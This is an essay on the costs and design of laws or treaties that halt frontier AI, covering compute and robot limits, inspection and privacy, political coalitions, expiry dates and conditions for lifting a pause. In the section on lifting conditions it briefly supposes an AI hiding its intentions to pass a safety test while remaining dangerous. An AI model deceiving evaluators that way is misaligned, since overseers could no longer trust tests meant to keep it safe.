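Plan A does nearly the opposite, holding back new methods while letting computing grow enormously. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson warns that this makes the pause unstable. Companies could still study new algorithms if they published them, and governments would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. A company or country that cheated could adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once and perhaps have superintelligence within a week. Each year, more of them would have enough computing to try. *Additional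 research for Plan A* suggests addressing this problem with a version that mainly limits computing, which would also be easier to enforce.

A government that wants to hold AI's abilities fixed for a decade therefore has to restrict computing, which robots and everyday AI also need, or restrict what researchers may try and what they may tell each other. Some supporters would restrict research severely. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wanted to ban founding AI laboratories, paying researchers and training new ones, and in the meantime to limit what researchers may publish. A member of the project replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if the political will existed and someone found a way to reduce that harm.

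### Science without better AI

A halt would also slow other research directly, because scientists would have to do without better AI. Patients could wait longer for new drugs even if precautionary regulation didn't spread to medicine.

How much a field would lose from a halt depends on what else holds it back. Suppose a new drug takes four years of laboratory work and six years of clinical trials. If today's AI halves the laboratory work, the total falls to eight years. Better AI might cut the laboratory work to six months, bringing the total to six and a half years. The halt would then delay each drug by a year and a half, and shortening trials by a quarter would make up for it. A superintelligence might do far more, for instance by predicting side effects so well that small trials were enough, and no reform of the trials could replace that.

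Scientists would also still be learning to use the AI they already had. In an interview summarized in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo expects that even AI frozen at today's level would, over twenty years, change the world about as much as the internet did. A halt can also make existing AI more plentiful. In *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the scenario, Hamamoto (2026) notes that the amount of AI available to users roughly doubles under Plan S, because chips move from training models to running them. If governments enforced the halt by limiting the supply of chips, this increase would not happen, and robot makers and laboratories would also be short of chips.

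### An agency to copy

Legislators who want to control a new danger often borrow an existing design. When governments banned chemical weapons in the 1990s, they created an inspectorate that drew on the experience of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had been inspecting civilian nuclear sites for decades. A system for controlling nuclear material thus helped bring inspections to an unrelated industry, and the inspectorate visits roughly 240 civilian chemical plants in a normal year.

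However, governments never created an inspectorate for biological weapons, although they had the same models to follow. Negotiations collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect its drug companies' trade secrets. If an AI treaty body worked well, somebody would surely propose one for biotechnology, but the industry would have a good chance of defeating it.

An AI licensing department could also start regulating other technologies. The NRC has lighter rules for fusion than for fission, which shows that an agency can treat two technologies differently. But fusion plants don't contain fission reactors, whereas many robots contain AI models, so a department that has to approve the model could easily end up approving the robot too. This is less likely with gene therapy, where AI may help design the product but isn't part of it.

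### Who would vote for a halt?

People who want to slow AI for different reasons want different restrictions. Kokotajlo's group mainly wants to slow AI that builds better AI. In September 2026, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that the leading companies spend around half of their computing on AI research and development, according to Hamamoto, and recommended reducing this to about 10%. The rest could go to customers and safety research, and prices would fall. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. They were also worried about frontier AI rather than products such as translation software.

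Many opponents of data centers live near a proposed site and worry instead about electricity bills, water and noise. These depend on the size of the data center, not on whether its chips train a superintelligence or recommend films. The March 2026 data center bill would stop data centers for either use. Under Plan A, by contrast, the world builds enough data centers to hold the equivalent of 60 billion H100 chips by 2034. Supporters of the bill and supporters of Plan A could both tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, yet disagree about whether to approve the next data center.

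They might still vote together. Suppose that 35 of 100 legislators want to halt only frontier AI, 20 want to stop new data centers, and 45 want neither. The first two groups can pass a combined bill, though neither can pass its own. Supporters of the narrow halt would have a reason to accept restrictions on ordinary AI that they don't want. Or they could look for 16 more votes among the other 45, perhaps by offering faster permits for power plants, a version of the trade Mowshowitz proposed.

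One advantage of the broad bargain is that some people who fear superintelligence also like the idea of fewer chips. Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion favored heavily restricting the supply of computing while methods kept improving, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That participant does not object to everyday AI but could agree with opponents of data centers on a policy that would restrict it.

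Robots could divide the coalition differently. *Plan A by AI 2040* says there is some risk that Democrats would demand strict limits on robots to protect jobs while Republicans demanded loose ones to create wealth. It also predicts political pressure for something like a robot limit before 2031, with or without a treaty. If that happens, fear of unemployment will be a shared cause of restrictions on AI and robots, so the robot limits could not all be blamed on the halt.

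The 2026 bills give only a little evidence about which coalition would win. Sanders backed both the data center bill in March and the superintelligence bill in September, so the two causes already share a leader. But the later bill is narrower, and Casar's assurance that it would not pause all AI suggests he thought a narrow bill would be easier to defend.

### What Plan A would restrict

Plan A restricts other technologies on purpose. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Their companies declare their chips, and all new training stops while existing models keep running. Training resumes in 2030, with nearly all AI research open to the public. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the countries pause again to work on safety. Each country regulates its own companies, and the other countries check that it does.

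By then AI can run factories that build robots, which build more factories. In the scenario, as quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, the countries "restrict AI-enabled industry to special economic zones" that they monitor much as they monitor data centers. They also agree that production of robots and computing may grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots, and companies must buy permits for around $200,000 per robot. The countries divide the world's robots and computing, with 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else.

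Fear of biological weapons is one reason for these rules. Another, which Alexander gives in his post for Astral Codex Ten, is that uneven economic growth could start an arms race of its own. In his example, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage within ten years and could easily crush China. Limits on robots also make it harder for a country to rebuild chip factories quickly if the deal collapses.

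At $200,000 each, permits for 80 million robots would cost $16 trillion, about half of what the American economy now produces in a year. By Hamamoto's account, most of the money from robot and computing permits goes to American adults, who each receive $45,000 in 2032.

Yet in the same scenario, the economy grows faster than it ever has. American output grows by about 50% in 2032 and by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. A reader's comment under AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s and would grow more without "the severe limits on AI progress and robot production".

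Industries could grow enormously even under severe limits, because the limits apply to a boom that AI creates. An industry that quadruples its output every year for five years ends up making about 1,000 times as much. The world had fewer than 5 million industrial robots in 2024, so a robot maker would sell far more under Plan A's limits than it does now, though less than it could without them.

This defense of Plan A depends on the boom happening. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, seriously doubts that 50% growth in a year is realistic. *Plan A by AI 2040* offers a guess of 30% to 60% a year, under weaker restrictions than the plan recommends. If growth were much slower, the limits on quantity would hardly matter, since a cap of fourfold growth doesn't restrain an industry that grows by 10%. But the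 zones and inspections would apply however slowly the economy grew, and by the 2030s almost any factory might count as AI-enabled.

### What the inspectors could see

The monitoring in Plan A also covers what other industries do with AI. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, would have companies keep records when they use AI to build robots, chips or chipmaking equipment, or for research relevant to engineered pandemics. Doctors, lawyers and architects could generally use AI in private, but only models behind the frontier could run with no record at all.

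*AI 2040*, a critical forum post, argues that the plan would leave very little privacy. The plan would limit fully private use worldwide to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, and would allow another 100 million with partial protection. Unprotected use would be capped at 100 billion, so only about one chip in a million would be fully private. *AI 2040* predicts that nearly all business, engineering and politics will involve AI by then, and compares the plan to giving governments physical access to every file on everyone's computer.

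In a reply to the post, one of the scenario's authors said that Plan A would still work with much more private use, and that most rival plans would be worse for privacy because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI. Another reader doubted that the privacy rules would survive, because the governments in charge could agree to drop them and would gain power by doing so.

These powers could affect technologies unrelated to superintelligence. Governments have rules on drones, chemicals and drugs that they enforce loosely because they can't see what everyone is doing. If inspectors could read engineers' exchanges with AI, governments could enforce those rules strictly without passing new ones.

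The post also objects that Plan A has no fixed procedure for deciding what to ban. In the scenario, Chinese regulators want to allow a new training method and American regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The scenario's writers defended this flexibility but said they would welcome proposals for a better structure. Without a fixed procedure, no text limits what the countries may restrict next, which could include a robot maker's products.

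### What other fields might gain

A halt would free some resources that frontier AI now uses. If AI companies cut the share of their computing used for research from half to a tenth, as Kokotajlo recommends, the computing left for everything else would rise by 80%. Companies that stopped planning larger training runs would also need fewer turbines, transformers and electricians, leaving more for other uses.

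The gain for research elsewhere is likely to be small. If a halt freed $200 billion a year of investment and a tenth of it went into research in other fields, that would add $20 billion, or about 2% of what Americans already spend on research and development. Investors might also have less to spend, since a halt would probably crash AI companies' shares. Talented people don't always move to another technology either. After Congress canceled a giant particle collider in Texas in 1993, some of its physicists went to work on Wall Street.

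Supporters of a halt also hope that people would trust technology more if they saw governments controlling its most dangerous forms. An experiment on mobile phones casts some doubt on this. The psychologists Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz reported in 2005 that telling people about precautions against the phones' radio waves tended to make them more worried and did not increase their trust in public health protection. People apparently took the precautions as a sign that there was something to fear. A halt might likewise make patients more nervous about AI in hospitals, though the experiment gives no reason to expect them to become nervous about vaccines.

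### Drafting a halt that stays narrow

A precise definition would keep courts and officials from applying the halt to things its drafters never considered, as European judges did when they applied existing GMO rules to gene-edited crops. The limit on computing would still have to fall as AI came to need less of it, but the law could require legislators to approve each large extension. For example, a law could start the limit at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and lower it by a formula each year, but never below 10<sup>24</sup> without a new vote. If the computing needed halves every eight months, the limit would reach that floor after about four and a half years. Legislators would then have to decide openly whether to regulate smaller computers. If they couldn't agree, developers would gradually become able to build what the law had once prevented, so the added risk would start low and grow every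 year.

A law that exempted narrow AI, meaning systems that do one job, such as reading X-rays or forecasting the weather, would protect ordinary AI and reduce the harm to other research. But a developer could train a powerful general model and call it medical software. To catch this, inspectors would have to examine what developers were training, so a more exact exemption requires more intrusive enforcement. An exemption for every model below a certain size would be easier to check, but it would forbid large harmless models and might permit small dangerous ones.

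Exemptions can also make a halt safer. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, gives a 95% chance of a great outcome if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50% if they only impose harsh limits on computing with no exemption for safety research, and 20% if they don't slow AI at all. The exact numbers are unreliable, since another co-author, Eli Lifland, puts the chance of a great future under Plan A at 42%, though his estimate allows for ordinary mistakes and the 95% does not. But if the ranking is right, harsh limits with no exemption, which need the fewest inspectors, are a good deal less safe than a rule that experts administer well.

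A law could also protect chip suppliers from liability when a customer who bought chips for an exempt use breaks the rules. Galasso and Luo's study of medical implants suggests that suppliers may otherwise abandon small markets. This protection would stop the halt from spreading to other technologies through shared suppliers, with little loss of safety as long as suppliers still had to report suspicious orders.

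Legislators could allow the AI agency to license only large training runs, and leave robots, drugs and reactors to the agencies that already oversee them. This would make it harder for AI inspectors to extend their authority, though a legislature could still create similar agencies for other technologies. Some dangers might also go unaddressed. For instance, if an AI model helped someone design a virus, neither the AI agency nor the health department might consider it their job. A single-purpose agency also closes when its purpose ends, so its staff have a personal reason to find that AI is still too dangerous. Congress could reduce that problem by borrowing the staff from other departments and guaranteeing them their old jobs.

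**Expiry dates.** An expiry date would do most to prevent a permanent halt, but it would end the halt on a day that somebody chose years earlier, whether or not anyone had learned to make AI safe. Even if legislators could renew it, they might fail to. If a halt needs renewal every two years and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the chance that it lasts twenty years is

0.9<sup>9</sup> ≈ 39%.

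A halt with five-year terms would need only three renewals, and would have a 73% chance of getting them all. Companies would also stockpile chips before the expiry date, and might all start training as soon as the halt ended. If renewal became a formality, as it has for the American restriction on heritable gene editing, the halt would be less likely to lapse, but the expiry date would no longer keep it from becoming permanent.

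An expiry date on the ban itself therefore defeats the purpose of a halt meant to last until AI is shown to be safe, unless renewal is nearly automatic. Supporters of Plan A would answer that a halt will probably end early anyway. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimated chance of about 50% that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. *A short summary of AI 2040* also says that the best versions of Plan S would stop AI for several years and then resume under a better plan. If a halt is likely to collapse, it may be safer to plan its end.

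A better compromise is to put expiry dates on the powers that reach beyond frontier AI. The ban on the largest training runs could last until the conditions for lifting it were met, while the powers to limit robots, inspect private AI use and control small clusters would lapse every three years unless legislators renewed them separately. If a renewal failed, the halt would become easier to evade, but it would not end immediately.

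**Conditions for lifting.** If the law stated what evidence would end the halt, officials would find it harder to keep asking for more. But nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough. If an AI can hide its intentions, it could pass a test that legislators wrote in 2027 and still be dangerous. A vague condition such as scientific consensus avoids committing to an inadequate test, but it lets officials keep the halt in place forever. Plan A permits the pause to go on indefinitely if nobody solves the problem.

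Legislators could instead regulate how officials decide. The law might let the agency raise the limit in small steps, require it to answer each application within a year, and make it publish what further evidence would change its decision. Under Plan A, the countries raise the ceiling together in steps, so they can learn from each level before allowing the next. Raising the limit in steps adds little risk at low levels of ability, but it gives less assurance near superintelligence, where one wrong step could be impossible to recover from.

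A law that halted frontier AI could also speed up permits for reactors, housing or drug trials. This would not stop precautionary regulation from spreading to other technologies, but it could offset some of the damage. It would also give people who fear stagnation a reason to join the coalition behind the halt, in place of people who want broader bans. The faster permits have to be in the same law, because legislators could easily break a promise to loosen other rules later. The added risk from AI would be small, though cheaper electricity would make a secret data center slightly cheaper to run. Faster drug trials or reactor approvals could cause accidents, and legislators would have to judge those risks separately.

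None of these clauses would bind a later legislature, which could delete the exemptions and keep the ban. A treaty is harder to change, because the United States and China would both have to agree to widen or narrow what it covers.
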